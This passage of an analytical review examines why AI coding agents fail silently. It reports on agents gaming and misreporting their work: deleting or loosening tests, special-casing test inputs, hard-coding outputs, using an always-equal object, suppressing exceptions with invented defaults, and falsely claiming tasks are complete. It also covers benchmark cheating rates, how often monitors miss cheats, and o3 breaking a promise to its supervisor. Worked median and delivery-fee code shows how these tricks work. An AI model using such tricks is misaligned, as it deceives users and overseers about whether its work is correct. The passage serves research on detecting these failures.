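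HumanEval is a different task from the puzzles, but the researchers presented it in the same way, with tests the model could see. A user's request for a data-cleaning script, with no tests supplied, differs more from the puzzles than HumanEval does. The evidence therefore gives the fifth premise some support for tricks but is mostly against it for ordinary mistakes.

### A rejected patch earns the same as a crash

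Even if all five premises hold, the argument applies only to wrong results that pass the training check. A wrong result that the check rejects earns 0, just like a crash or a plain admission of failure. If the grader has a hidden leap-year test, for example, the reward gives the agent no direct reason to prefer a patch that breaks on leap years over a crash.

However, an outcome reward can favour silent failure indirectly, even if the check never makes a mistake. Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times. It submits a patch in four attempts, one of which is correct, and reports in the other four that it couldn't find the bug. The correct patch gets +2.65, and the other seven attempts get −0.38 each. A wrong patch therefore does no better than an admission, but the four submissions total about +1.51 (2.65 − 3 × 0.38), while the four admissions total about −1.51.

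If the agent submits good and bad patches out of the same habit, training strengthens that habit and weakens the habit of admitting failure. Later, on a task it can't solve, the agent may submit a wrong patch where it would once have said it was stuck. For a user without the right test, that turns a visible failure into a silent one. GRPO won't correct this on tasks where all eight attempts fail, because those tasks give no training signal.

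The strength of this effect depends on how well the agent can tell its good patches from its bad ones. An agent that could do this perfectly might learn to submit the good ones and keep admitting failure when it had none. The agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested seemed to have trouble telling fixed code from broken code, which suggests that many agents are far from perfect at this.

Extra rewards can make things worse. Some developers add a small bonus for qualities such as correct formatting, as *Countdown-Code* does. A group in which every attempt fails can then still produce a training signal. If one of eight failed attempts earns a bonus of 0.1 and the others earn nothing, its advantage is +2.65, the same as for a lone correct solution. This happens because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor as the reward.

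*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) works out this amplification for agents that rarely succeed. Some versions of GRPO discard groups whose attempts all score the same, but *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) warns that this safeguard can fail if it uses the combined score. A bonus for output that merely looks complete would therefore directly favour failures that look finished.

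### Human raters

Parris proposes a related explanation, the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis. When developers train models on human feedback, they reward outputs that people rate highly. Parris suggests that raters penalize a program that crashes much more than one that returns a wrong or degraded result. Over many rounds of training, models would therefore learn to write code that fails silently.

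The hypothesis works differently from the argument about automatic tests. A test suite gives zero to both a crash and a wrong answer it rejects. A human rater might give the crash one point out of ten and the wrong answer six, which would directly favour the wrong answer. This requires no trick, and it applies even if the agent has no chance of getting the task right.

An outcome reward would favour silent failure only if raters missed the error or didn't mind it much. A rater who ran the program on awkward inputs might well score a confident wrong answer below an error message. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2024), Karpathy made a similar point about human feedback in general, calling it a proxy for "what looks good to humans" rather than for solving the problem.

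The two arguments coincide when an automatic check is very shallow. If the check tests only whether a script runs to the end, a script that crashes gets a reward of 0 and one that finishes with a wrong answer gets 1, much as they would from a careless rater.

Parris compares AI-written code with human-written code, so his measurements can't show which stage of training made the difference, or whether training did at all. He lists a controlled comparison of models before and after training on human feedback as future work.

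### Rival explanations

Silent failures might also have little to do with rewards for passing tests. Models learn to program from human code, and people swallow exceptions too. Parris found the same patterns in human-written code, although at a lower rate. Kalai and colleagues argue more generally that models reproduce errors from their training text. If the habit comes from human code, it should be present before any reinforcement learning, as it was for the wrong programs in Zhang's study.

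However, a habit that a model learns by imitation can still originate from another model's reward. Some models learned to cheat by imitating o4-mini's solutions, and o4-mini may have learned to cheat from its own reinforcement learning.

Human raters' preferences are another possible cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. This could explain why an agent's final message sounds confident, which a reward based only on tests doesn't explain. The idea is similar to Parris's hypothesis but broader, since it covers how an agent describes its work as well as the code it writes. Most commercial agents have been trained on both human ratings and test results, so we can't tell from their behaviour alone which is responsible.

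The simplest rival explanation is that agents have improved. An agent that no longer makes syntax errors or calls functions that don't exist will fail mostly by misreading the task or missing a rare case, and those failures don't produce visible errors. Zhang cites Zhou and colleagues, who found that stronger models' errors in mathematics, factual knowledge and reasoning in language are harder to detect. Agent A fits the simplest version of this explanation.

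Greater ability can also turn a visible error into a silent failure on the same task. For example, a weak agent might crash while parsing a file of sales records, while a more capable one might parse the file but misunderstand how the company records refunds and return a wrong total. This can happen even when the check is sound and nothing rewards the wrong total. Comparing one agent before and after training therefore isn't enough to blame the reward, even if the comparison follows every task. That would take a design like Zhang's, in which two copies of a model go through the same training except for the check.

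## Weakened tests, special cases and hard-coded outputs

An outcome reward seems more likely to reinforce a trick that works on many tasks, such as gaming tests, than a bug that happens to pass on one task. An agent that can't write a working solution can sometimes change the test, or write code that handles little beyond what the test checks. The test run then shows no failures, and a user who relies on it will think the work is finished.

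### One function and its tests

Suppose a Python function should return the median of a list, which is the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The existing version handles only odd lengths.

```python
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]

assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
```

The second test fails because the function returns 3. An honest fix would average the two middle values.

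An agent could instead delete the second test, or edit it to expect 3. The function would still be just as wrong, but it would pass any check that runs the tests as the agent left them. Running the original tests would expose this immediately, as would checking which files the agent changed.

Loosening the assertion is harder to notice. The agent might require only that the result lie between 2 and 3. The test still exists, still calls the function on the same list and would reject a wildly wrong answer, so a reviewer who skims the change may let it through. Running the original tests exposes this too. If nobody kept a copy, a reviewer can run the loosened test on a deliberately broken version of the function and see whether the test passes.

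Special-casing leaves the tests alone and changes the function:

```python
def median(xs):
    if xs == [4, 1, 3, 2]:
        return 2.5
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]
```

This version checks for the list used in the test and handles it separately. It passes the original tests, so locking the test files does not prevent this. A new input exposes the special case, since `median([10, 20])` returns 20 when the answer is 15. Reading the code also reveals it in a function this short, but works less well for a change spread over several files.

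A hard-coded output is a fixed answer returned in place of a computation. If the even-length test were the only one, the whole function could be `return 2.5`. A second test with a different expected answer would fail, so hard-coding alone passes only checks with a single expected result, such as a script that must print one total. Hard-coded outputs often occur inside special cases, as in the example above, but a special case can instead run the correct calculation on only the inputs in the tests.

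New inputs expose all of these tricks if they include a list of even length. But someone has to think of that case, as the person who wrote the original test already had.

### Copied fixes

Some shortcuts produce a correct result. An agent might copy a number from an answer file, or find a later commit in the repository's history that fixed `median` and copy the fix. If the instructions prohibited this, the agent cheated, but the function now works on every list.

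This kind of cheating can be common when models can look up the answer. *ProgramBench* (2026) asks models to rebuild existing programs from scratch. In one variant, the models had open internet access, but the system prompt forbade cheating. Nine language-model judges, deciding by majority vote, flagged violations in 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, including 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, but in only 1% for the weaker GPT-5 mini. In the vast majority of violations, the model looked up the original source code.

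Cursor, which makes a coding editor and its own coding models, compared models' scores under a standard test setup and a stricter one. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting passed 91.2% under the standard setup and 82.0% under the strict one. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but it acknowledged that its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap in the study on SWE-bench Pro, and that this score reflected both coding ability and access to known fixes. A gap like this means that the benchmark overstates the model's skill, but it doesn't mean that about 9% of Opus 4.8's patches are broken, because a copied fix usually works.

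Counts of "cheating" or "reward hacking" often put copied fixes and gamed tests together. For the question of silent failure they need separating.

### Tasks with no honest pass

On an ordinary benchmark, someone has to inspect each passing solution to tell whether the agent cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids most of this work by using tasks that an agent can't pass honestly. It consists of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of algorithmic programming problems, with tests that Claude Sonnet 4 altered to contradict the task descriptions.

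Each task has two altered versions. The "one-off" version changes a single expected value. In one example, a function must count the integers between 10 and 20 that meet certain conditions. The right answer is 2, but the altered test passes only if the function returns 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the original assertion and adds another that contradicts it, so no ordinary function can pass both.

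The agents could read and edit the tests. Their instructions were to follow the description where it conflicted with the tests, and not to modify them. They could submit several times, and after each failed submission they saw which tests had failed. Any pass counts as cheating, including one an agent gets by changing the tests, so the ideal score is 0%.

To make sure the SWE-bench tasks were impossible, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on the accepted fix and the unrepaired code, and dropped any task where either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They did not run this check on the LiveCodeBench problems because those have no standard solutions to run.

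The rates on the one-off SWE-bench tasks were high:

| Model | Share of impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting versions, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. The models cheated far less on the algorithmic problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. More capable models generally cheated more, but the two newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

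The models also cheated in different ways. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which accounted for over 79% of their cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI's models edited tests too, but they also special-cased inputs and used two tricks that are harder to spot. In a Django task where a test required one error code to equal two different strings, GPT-5 replaced the error code with an object whose equality operator returns true for any string. Testing that the object does not equal some third string would expose this. The other trick is to keep hidden state between calls. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which occasionally did this too, wrote a database client that counted its calls and returned a different database name on the second one. A third call would expose this.

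These differences matter because a pass on an impossible task is not necessarily a silent failure. In a scikit-learn task, the altered test wrongly required a copied object to hold a different class from the original. Sonnet 3.7 reversed the assertion and added a comment explaining why the test had been wrong. This broke an explicit instruction, but the edited test was correct and the edit did not harm the program. GPT-5's equality operator, however, returns wrong results whenever later code compares the error code with a string. A model that cheats by editing tests may therefore leave more working programs than one that cheats at the same rate by special-casing. Test edits aren't always harmless, though, because an agent facing two contradictory assertions can delete the correct one.

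A pass is strong evidence of gaming but doesn't prove it, since not every pass is a deliberate trick. In one task, Opus 4.1 had to stop Django's MySQL code from using two outdated option names, but the altered test required an outdated name to take priority. The model wrote code that passed the test and defended this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had made up the excuse or misunderstood the task. When they hid the tests, the pass rate fell to nearly zero, and most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from solutions that an agent had written broadly to cope with unexpected tests.

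### What changes the rate

The prompt's wording had a very large effect on how often models cheated on the algorithmic problems. The loosest prompt asked the model to implement the function and pass all the tests, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. Under loose prompts, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. Under the strictest, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, where a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. The rates in the table come from the strict prompt.

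Letting the agents end the run by flagging the task for a human helped more. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's fell much less. This fits the earlier comparison with an exam that gives no marks for a blank, except that these models had already finished training, so the rates fell because they had a way to admit the problem, without any change to the reward.

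By contrast, allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate across models on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, while raising the honest pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. Making the tests read-only worked well against Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but models could still use special-casing and the equality trick.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, later used the benchmark to measure the effect of training. After reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded hacks, the small open model gpt-oss-20b cheated on 38% of the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, up from 3% before. Its cheating rate on the impossible SWE-bench tasks rose only slightly.

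### Test edits during training

Most of the models that *Countdown-Code* trained directly with reinforcement learning never learned to cheat, but agents that work on repositories do try shortcuts during training. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, describe a system for training coding agents through existing agent programs such as Claude Code. During its development, before they added defences, they recorded three kinds of shortcut:

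| Behaviour | Incidence |
|---|---|
| Editing test files | 2.4–19.4% |
| Reading the repository's version history | 4.6–20.5% |
| Downloading the reference fix | 1.9% |

Only the first can weaken a test. The other two are ways of finding a fix to copy.

Du and colleagues do not say what these are percentages of. If they are shares of attempts, test edits were common enough to matter. The main training runs made eight attempts at each task. If 2.4% of attempts edit a test and the edits fall at random, about 18% of groups of eight contain at least one. At 19.4%, about 82% do. The edits probably cluster on certain tasks, which would lower both figures, but a trick this frequent still turns up far more often than the one-in-a-hundred trick in the earlier GRPO example, which appeared in about 8% of groups.

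Some of the edits may have been legitimate, since an agent that fixes a bug may add a test for it, as programmers often do. Du and colleagues classify all test edits as shortcuts and don't report how many removed or loosened an assertion, so the 19.4% is best read as an upper limit on weakened tests in those runs. The figure also doesn't show how many edits earned a reward, which depends on whether the grader used the edited files.

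They also found that in about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected, the grading program mistakenly applied the reference fix itself, so the reward no longer depended on what the agent had done. This may damage training less than a gamed test does. If all eight attempts at such a task pass, the group gives no training signal, whereas a gamed pass that is the only pass in its group is reinforced as strongly as possible.

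### Rates for newer models

Anthropic has tested its models on impossible coding tasks since at least 2025, when it included such a test in the system card (a report on pre-release safety tests) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, 2025). It corrected the test's numbers that September. Zhong and colleagues note that the system card for Opus 4.1 did not disclose how Anthropic built or scored its tasks. The rates in that card can therefore be compared across Claude models, but not with rates from ImpossibleBench.

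*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, hacked 37.5% of the impossible coding problems without a prompt against hacking and 20.0% with one. The older Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% without the prompt and 37.5% with it. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have had as few as 40 attempts. If so, Mythos Preview hacked just three fewer attempts than Opus 4.6 without the prompt, and only the improvement with the prompt looks substantial.

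Anthropic also tried impossible tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. Mythos Preview hacked 13.3% of these under a neutral prompt and 3.8% under the prompt against hacking. The prompt against hacking seems to have raised Opus 4.6's rate, from 24.0% to 31.6%. An instruction not to cheat evidently doesn't work reliably across models and tasks.

Anthropic describes its later models as better behaved overall. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best results so far on an automated audit of thousands of simulated scenarios, and that the company's alignment testing now covers impossible tasks more broadly. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports the company's claim that the model behind its November 2026 releases matched or beat recent versions on most alignment measures.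 Neither statement gives a rate of test gaming, which could rise even if most alignment measures improve.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports outside counts of how often a pass by either company's newer models was "unearned" on benchmarks whose tasks are meant to be solvable. The last column shows the 95% confidence interval for each rate.

| Model | Benchmark | Unearned passes | Interval |
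|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex | SWE-bench Pro | 29 of 104 | 20–37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-bench Pro | 2 of 104 | 0.5–7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | SWE-bench Pro | 4 of 96 | 2–10% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | SWE-bench Pro | 0 of 36 | 0–10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE Atlas TW | 4 of 48 | 3–20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | SWE Atlas TW | 0 of 41 | 0–9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | MCP Atlas | 10 of 295 | 2–6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | MCP Atlas | 1 of 184 | 0.1–3% |
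| Claude Opus 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 0 of 67 | 0–5% |

The drop in the rate of unearned passes from GPT-5.1 Codex to its successors is too large to be chance, but the rest of the table supports few rankings. Fable 5.1 had no unearned passes in 36 results on SWE-bench Pro, but its true rate could still be almost one in ten, and these results don't distinguish it from Astra. Unearned passes also include copied fixes, so the counts give only a loose upper limit on how often the models weakened or special-cased a test.

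Cheating can be rare on some benchmarks and a serious problem on others. Zhong and colleagues recount that METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, had earlier seen o3 replace the function that timed its program in order to fool the scoring. In June 2026 METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. The estimate is 11.3 hours if runs with cheating count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes.

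The two figures describe the same model, but the larger is more than twenty times the smaller. The estimate depends on how quickly success drops as tasks get longer, so a modest number of cheated passes on the longest tasks can change it a lot. METR does not consider either figure robust, and counting every cheated run as a failure is too strict if the model could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Still, someone who trusted the automatic scorer would have estimated 270 hours.

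### Impossible tasks and ordinary work

A benchmark like ImpossibleBench may encourage the behaviour it measures. Ordinary tests mostly agree with the task, so an agent that does the work well will usually pass them. In ImpossibleBench the agent can't pass honestly, and it is told after each submission that it has failed. The strict prompt told it to stop at a flawed test, but in the main experiments the surrounding program kept asking it to continue. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% once it could call for a human, which suggests that much of its cheating came from this setup.

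The objection is right about frequency. A rate on impossible tasks measures how often an agent games the tests when it cannot pass them honestly. Suppose an agent solves 90 of 100 ordinary tasks honestly and games the tests on 40% of the other ten. It produces four gamed results and six visible failures. Only 4% of all tasks end in gaming, and four of the 94 results that look finished are wrong, which is also about 4%. Yet 40% of the agent's failures are silent for a user who relies on the tests. High rates on impossible tasks are therefore compatible with the low counts for recent models on SWE-bench Pro.

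Even the 40% may not apply to tasks that are possible but too hard for the agent. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated most on the impossible versions of easy tasks, though they had expected more cheating on harder ones. They suggest that cheating in a large codebase is also hard, because the agent must first understand the code well enough to find a shortcut. If so, multiplying an agent's failure rate by its cheating rate on impossible tasks will tend to overestimate cheating in ordinary use.

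However, agents can face the same choice in unaltered tasks, since OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many tests that reject correct patches. Agents also game tests that they could have passed honestly. Zhong and colleagues ran a monitoring model over successful runs on the original, solvable benchmarks and inspected some of the runs it flagged. In most of the runs they inspected, the agent had cheated by editing tests or special-casing.

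Monitors of this kind also miss many cheats. On the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, where every pass counts as a cheat, they caught 86% to 89% of cheats. On the SWE-bench versions, the Claude Sonnet 4 monitor caught 42% to 50% and the Claude Opus 4 monitor caught 57% to 65%. If a gaming rate for ordinary repository work were based on such a monitor alone, it could be too low by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.4.

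Many requests come without tests, and the agent may then write its own. If it bases those tests on a misreading of the task, they will pass without being weakened. The misplaced matplotlib fix described earlier passed its agent's own tests this way, and a search for gamed tests would have flagged nothing.

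## Suppressed errors and invented default values

An agent can also pass intact tests by writing code that hides its own errors. Suppose an online shop adds a delivery fee to each product's price. The fees are in a database table called `delivery_fees`, but the agent misspells the name.

```python
def delivery_fee(db, product_id):
    try:
        row = db.execute(
            "SELECT fee FROM delivry_fees WHERE product_id = ?",
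            (product_id,),
        ).fetchone()
        return row[0]
    except Exception:
        return 0

def total_price(db, product_id, item_price):
    return item_price + delivery_fee(db, product_id)

def test_total_price(db):
    assert total_price(db, 7, 40) >= 40
```

The last function is an integration test, which checks that parts of a program work together, here the pricing code and the database. Product 7 costs 40 euros and its delivery fee is 6, so the total should be 46. Because the misspelled table doesn't exist, every query raises an error. The `except` line catches the error, the function returns a fee of 0, and the total is 40. The test passes because it only requires the total to be at least the item's price. Without the `try` block, the test would have stopped with a message about a missing table, and the typo would have taken a minute to fix.

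A test that required exactly 46 would catch the typo, but even with the right spelling, the function returns the wrong result when it can't reach the database. If the connection drops for ten minutes, every customer who orders in that time gets free delivery. Tests usually run against a working database, so nobody sees this failure unless they simulate an outage.

The substituted 0 is also hard to detect afterwards, because the shop delivers some products free and the code that calls `delivery_fee` can't distinguish a real 0 from a substitute. If a product has no recorded fee, `row` is `None` and `row[0]` raises an error, which the function also turns into 0. Returning `None` would have been safer here, because Python can't add `None` to a number and the program would have crashed one line later.

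In training, the loose test would give this version a reward of 1, and a version that crashed on the typo would get 0. But the `try` block raises the reward only if the test doesn't check the returned value. If the test required 46, the misspelled query would get 0 with or without the `try` block.

### When catching an error is sound

Programmers often catch errors for good reasons. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for software-engineering agents, describes good error handling as catching expected failures at the correct layer of the program and responding with suitable fallbacks, without suppressing unexpected exceptions.

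In the shop, `delivery_fee` is the wrong layer to handle a lost connection, because the right response depends on why the caller wants the fee. A checkout page could catch the error, try again, and, if that fails, show a message that the delivery fee is temporarily unavailable. A monthly accounting report should probably stop.

Some substitutes are harmless. If the service that picks related products is down, an online shop can leave the related-products panel empty so that customers can still buy something, which is better than crashing the whole page. A default can also be the correct value, as when a program waits 30 seconds for a reply because the user hasn't chosen another limit. The same default would hide a failure if the user had chosen a limit but the program couldn't read the settings file.

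A substitute value is a problem when a person or another part of the program will take it for a real one. Logging a warning doesn't prevent this, because the calling code still receives the 0. The warning helps only if someone reads the log, and in the personal-assistant failure that Wu described, nobody did for five days.

### Parris's scanner

Parris, who proposed the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis, built a scanner called AIRA to count patterns like these. AIRA applies fixed rules to source code without running it. Its 15 checks cover much more than `try` blocks.

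Six of them concern errors that disappear:

- code that reports success after a critical failure
- audit records that can vanish without notice
- exceptions that the code catches too broadly or neutralizes
- fallbacks scattered through the program
- return values such as `None` that could mean either "nothing there" or "the lookup failed"
- start-up code that carries on after an error

Another seven look for switches that disable safeguards, safety rules relaxed outside production, unsupervised background jobs, repeated writes without protection against duplicates, unpredictable settings in decision-making code, degraded output presented without a caveat, and tests that cover success much better than failure. The remaining two, which need a human reviewer, cover parallel pieces of code that no longer match and outputs that nobody can trace to a source. AIRA does not look for security flaws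 such as those Bai and colleagues found in patches that passed their tests.

Parris first ran the scanner on six business systems under development with AI tools. It reported 4,120 findings in 1,643 files, including 1,239 for broad exception handling. One system accounted for 85% of the findings. The audit included no human-written code for comparison, and Parris had first noticed the pattern in these same systems. The results therefore show that the scanner detects the pattern he had noticed, but not that AI tools produce more of it than people do.

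His second study, a pilot, compared 300 files from AI agents' merged pull requests with 300 files from older repositories, all last changed before 2022. The AI-attributed files had 80 high-severity findings and the human ones 61, which Parris reports as 1.32 times as many per file. Even if every finding were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, and the findings cluster. In the human TypeScript files, 22 of the 32 high-severity findings came from a single file. The human files also had more findings across all severities, 279 to 252.

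The third study was larger and better controlled. Parris matched 955 AI-attributed files with 955 human ones by language and size, and took no more than four human files from any repository. This time the AI-attributed files had 415 high-severity findings and the human files had 231, or 1.80 times as many per file for the AI-attributed files. The table shows high-severity findings per file in both comparisons.

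| | AI, pilot | Human, pilot | AI, matched study | Human, matched study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.682 | 0.367 |
| Python | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| TypeScript | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.319 | 0.224 |
| All files | 0.267 | 0.203 | 0.435 | 0.242 |

The matched study is much better evidence than the pilot, because the difference is larger and in the same direction in all three languages. The Python row is a reason for caution, though, because the rate for AI-attributed code nearly tripled between the studies while the rate for human code barely changed, even though both AI samples came from the same public collection of agents' pull requests. The result evidently depends a lot on which files are sampled.

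Parris also gives counts for six individual checks in the matched study. Exception handling had the largest gap, with 263 failures in the AI-attributed files and 185 in the human ones. AI-attributed code also did worse on safety rules relaxed outside production (23 to 13), but human code did worse on background jobs (80 to 96). The other three checks were about level:

| Check | AI-attributed | Human |
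|---|---|---|
| Degraded output without a caveat | 43 | 45 |
| Scattered fallbacks | 33 | 35 |
| Ambiguous return values | 30 | 32 |

This unevenness makes the study's result more credible, since a scanner biased against the style of AI-written code would probably have flagged it more often on every check. It also narrows the conclusion, because the AI-attributed code was no worse on the checks for fallbacks and ambiguous return values, which come closest to measuring invented defaults. The evidence points more specifically to exceptions that the code catches and hides.

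Each finding is also a pattern in the code, and AIRA can't determine whether the error that the pattern hides will ever occur. The 0.435 findings per file are therefore places where a silent failure could happen, some of which may be harmless. Parris says that the severity ratings are heuristic and that some fail-soft code is intentional. He designed the checks around his own hypothesis, built the scanner and ran all three studies alone, so it would help a lot if an independent team labelled a sample of the findings by hand.

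Parris compared the scanner with a language model, MiniMax-M2, on code from the largest of the six systems. On three files that the model could read in full, the scanner recorded 22 failed checks, and the model passed 17 of them. Parris takes this as a sign that models overlook hidden failures when they review code as well as when they write it. But the model may have been right to pass some of them, since the disagreement alone doesn't show which reviewer was wrong.

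Even a perfect scanner could not establish whether training causes any difference in error handling between agents and people, because agents may work on different kinds of projects, and their users may ask for code that never crashes.

### A missing column

In a January 2026 guest article for IEEE Spectrum, Jamie Twiss argued that coding assistants were moving from obvious failures, such as crashes, to code that runs without errors but is subtly wrong. According to hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026), which summarises the article, Twiss asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix code that could not be fixed because it referred to a column missing from a dataframe (a table of data in Python). Older models tended to point out the missing column or add defensive checks.

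Suppose a program calculates profit by subtracting a `cost` column from a `revenue` column, but the table has no `revenue` column, so it crashes. An assistant could stop the crash by creating the column and filling it with zeros, or by using a `list_price` column instead. Either change would produce a profit figure for every row, which would make the missing data much harder to notice than when the program crashed.

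The test isolates one decision and is easy to understand, but it is weak evidence. Its sample was small, which leaves the true rates uncertain. If a model invented a value in 3 of 10 attempts, for example, its true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The test also used a single contrived task with no honest solution, so, like ImpossibleBench, it can't measure how often the problem comes up in ordinary work.

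The request is ambiguous too. Someone who asks for a repair may want the program to run, and if the code refers to `revenue` and the data has a column called `Revenue`, a developer would be right to use that column. The more similar the available column, the more reasonable the guess. A bad guess is silent when the assistant doesn't mention it. A fairer test would vary how plausible the substitute is, let the model explain its choice, and count unmentioned guesses separately.

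"Defensive checks" can also mean either checks that stop with the message "column revenue not found", which keeps the failure visible, or checks that skip the calculation when the column is missing, which may hide it. Counting both as good answers would make the older models look better than they were.

Twiss also claims that the quality of the leading models levelled off during 2025 and then began to decline. Newer models have since improved on SWE-bench Verified, which makes a general decline unlikely. But most of those tasks have a solution, so a model could get better at them and still handle a missing column badly. The comparison also couldn't show that reinforcement learning was responsible, even if hundreds of runs gave the same result, because successive versions of ChatGPT differ in much more than their rewards.

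### Error handling and beliefs about the grader

A more direct experiment is to change only what a model believes the grader wants and see how it handles errors. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, as part of a larger study by Apollo Research and OpenAI.

Two copies of a model were trained on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards code that catches exceptions and returns a fallback, while another party (users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law) favours code that stops at the first problem. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. About 4,600 documents cover each side of the conflict. They describe the preferences but not how models behave, so that the model has no behaviour to imitate.

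Both copies then write code for the same tasks. The measure is the difference in log-odds between them:

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the share of programs that use `try` and `except` when the grader supposedly prefers them, and p₂ is the share when the other party supposedly does. If the shares were 80% and 40%, the gap would be 1.39 − (−0.41), or about 1.8. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the other party.

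The documents need to describe a conflict between the parties' preferences. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that wrote more `try` blocks might therefore have been trying to please its user.

The clearest results on error handling come from two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a copy of each with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, rewarding solutions that passed the unit tests, and both copies had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, both cheating models adapted their error handling to the grader's supposed preference more than the original models did. They did the same when choosing between single and double quotation marks, and between list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list) and loops,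 although neither choice affects what the code does. For comprehensions, the average difference linked to the grader's supposed preference grew from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

The effect did not appear in a longer agent task, where Kimi K2.5 almost never wrote a `try` block, regardless of the claims in the documents. Its reasoning in that task rarely mentioned those claims, so the model may not have recalled them.

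Højmark and colleagues also tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks and the three style choices, the model's preference for the grader grew during training, and this increase was very unlikely to be due to chance. An increase was much less certain on a set of 133 programming exercises, where its estimated probability was 60% to 81%, depending on which other party the grader was compared with. Since the o3 results combine error handling with quotation marks and comprehensions, they don't show how much error handling contributed to the increase.

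The same method had a large effect on honesty. In one task, an agent could get access to a file-editing tool only by promising its supervisor not to use it. The last o3 checkpoint broke the promise in 87% of runs when the documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, and in 9% when the two preferences were swapped. For the first checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. Without any documents, the last checkpoint's rate was close to 87%, so almost all of the effect on it came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

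These experiments make it plausible that a model could learn to suppress errors without being rewarded each time, by adopting whatever style it predicts graders will like. They don't show that graders reward suppressed errors, or that models predict such rewards without being trained to. Not all of the `try` blocks in the study are bad code. In one example, a model's plan was to catch some exceptions but raise an error if the input had the wrong type.

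The o3 checkpoints also give a little evidence about what happens without the invented documents. On the short Python tasks, the rate of `try` and `except` use was about equally close to one end of the scale at all four checkpoints, so reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have changed it much. This evidence is limited because a rate near the end of the scale has little room to move in one direction, and short exercises offer few chances for a database or network to fail. Still, if training had made o3 steadily more likely to guard against exceptions, as Karpathy's complaint suggests, the change could reasonably be expected to show up across these checkpoints.

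## Unwarranted claims that a task is complete

An agent's final message can hide a failure even when its code doesn't. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix the delivery-fee function and run the project's 40 tests. The agent edits the function and runs the tests, and two fail. Both failures appear in the log of the agent's commands and their output. But if the agent writes "Fixed, all tests pass" and the user reads only that message, the failures are silent to the user.

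That message is a false claim, because the log contradicts it. A claim can also go further than the evidence without contradicting it. If the agent tested the function only against a mock database, which returns prepared answers, then "delivery fees now work in the shop" may well be true, but the agent hasn't shown that it is. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) counts both kinds of claim as unfaithful but keeps them apart, since an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. A report can also mislead by leaving something out. If the agent ran 25 of the 40 tests and wrote only "I fixed the function", that could be true, but the user wouldn't learn that it skipped 15 tests.

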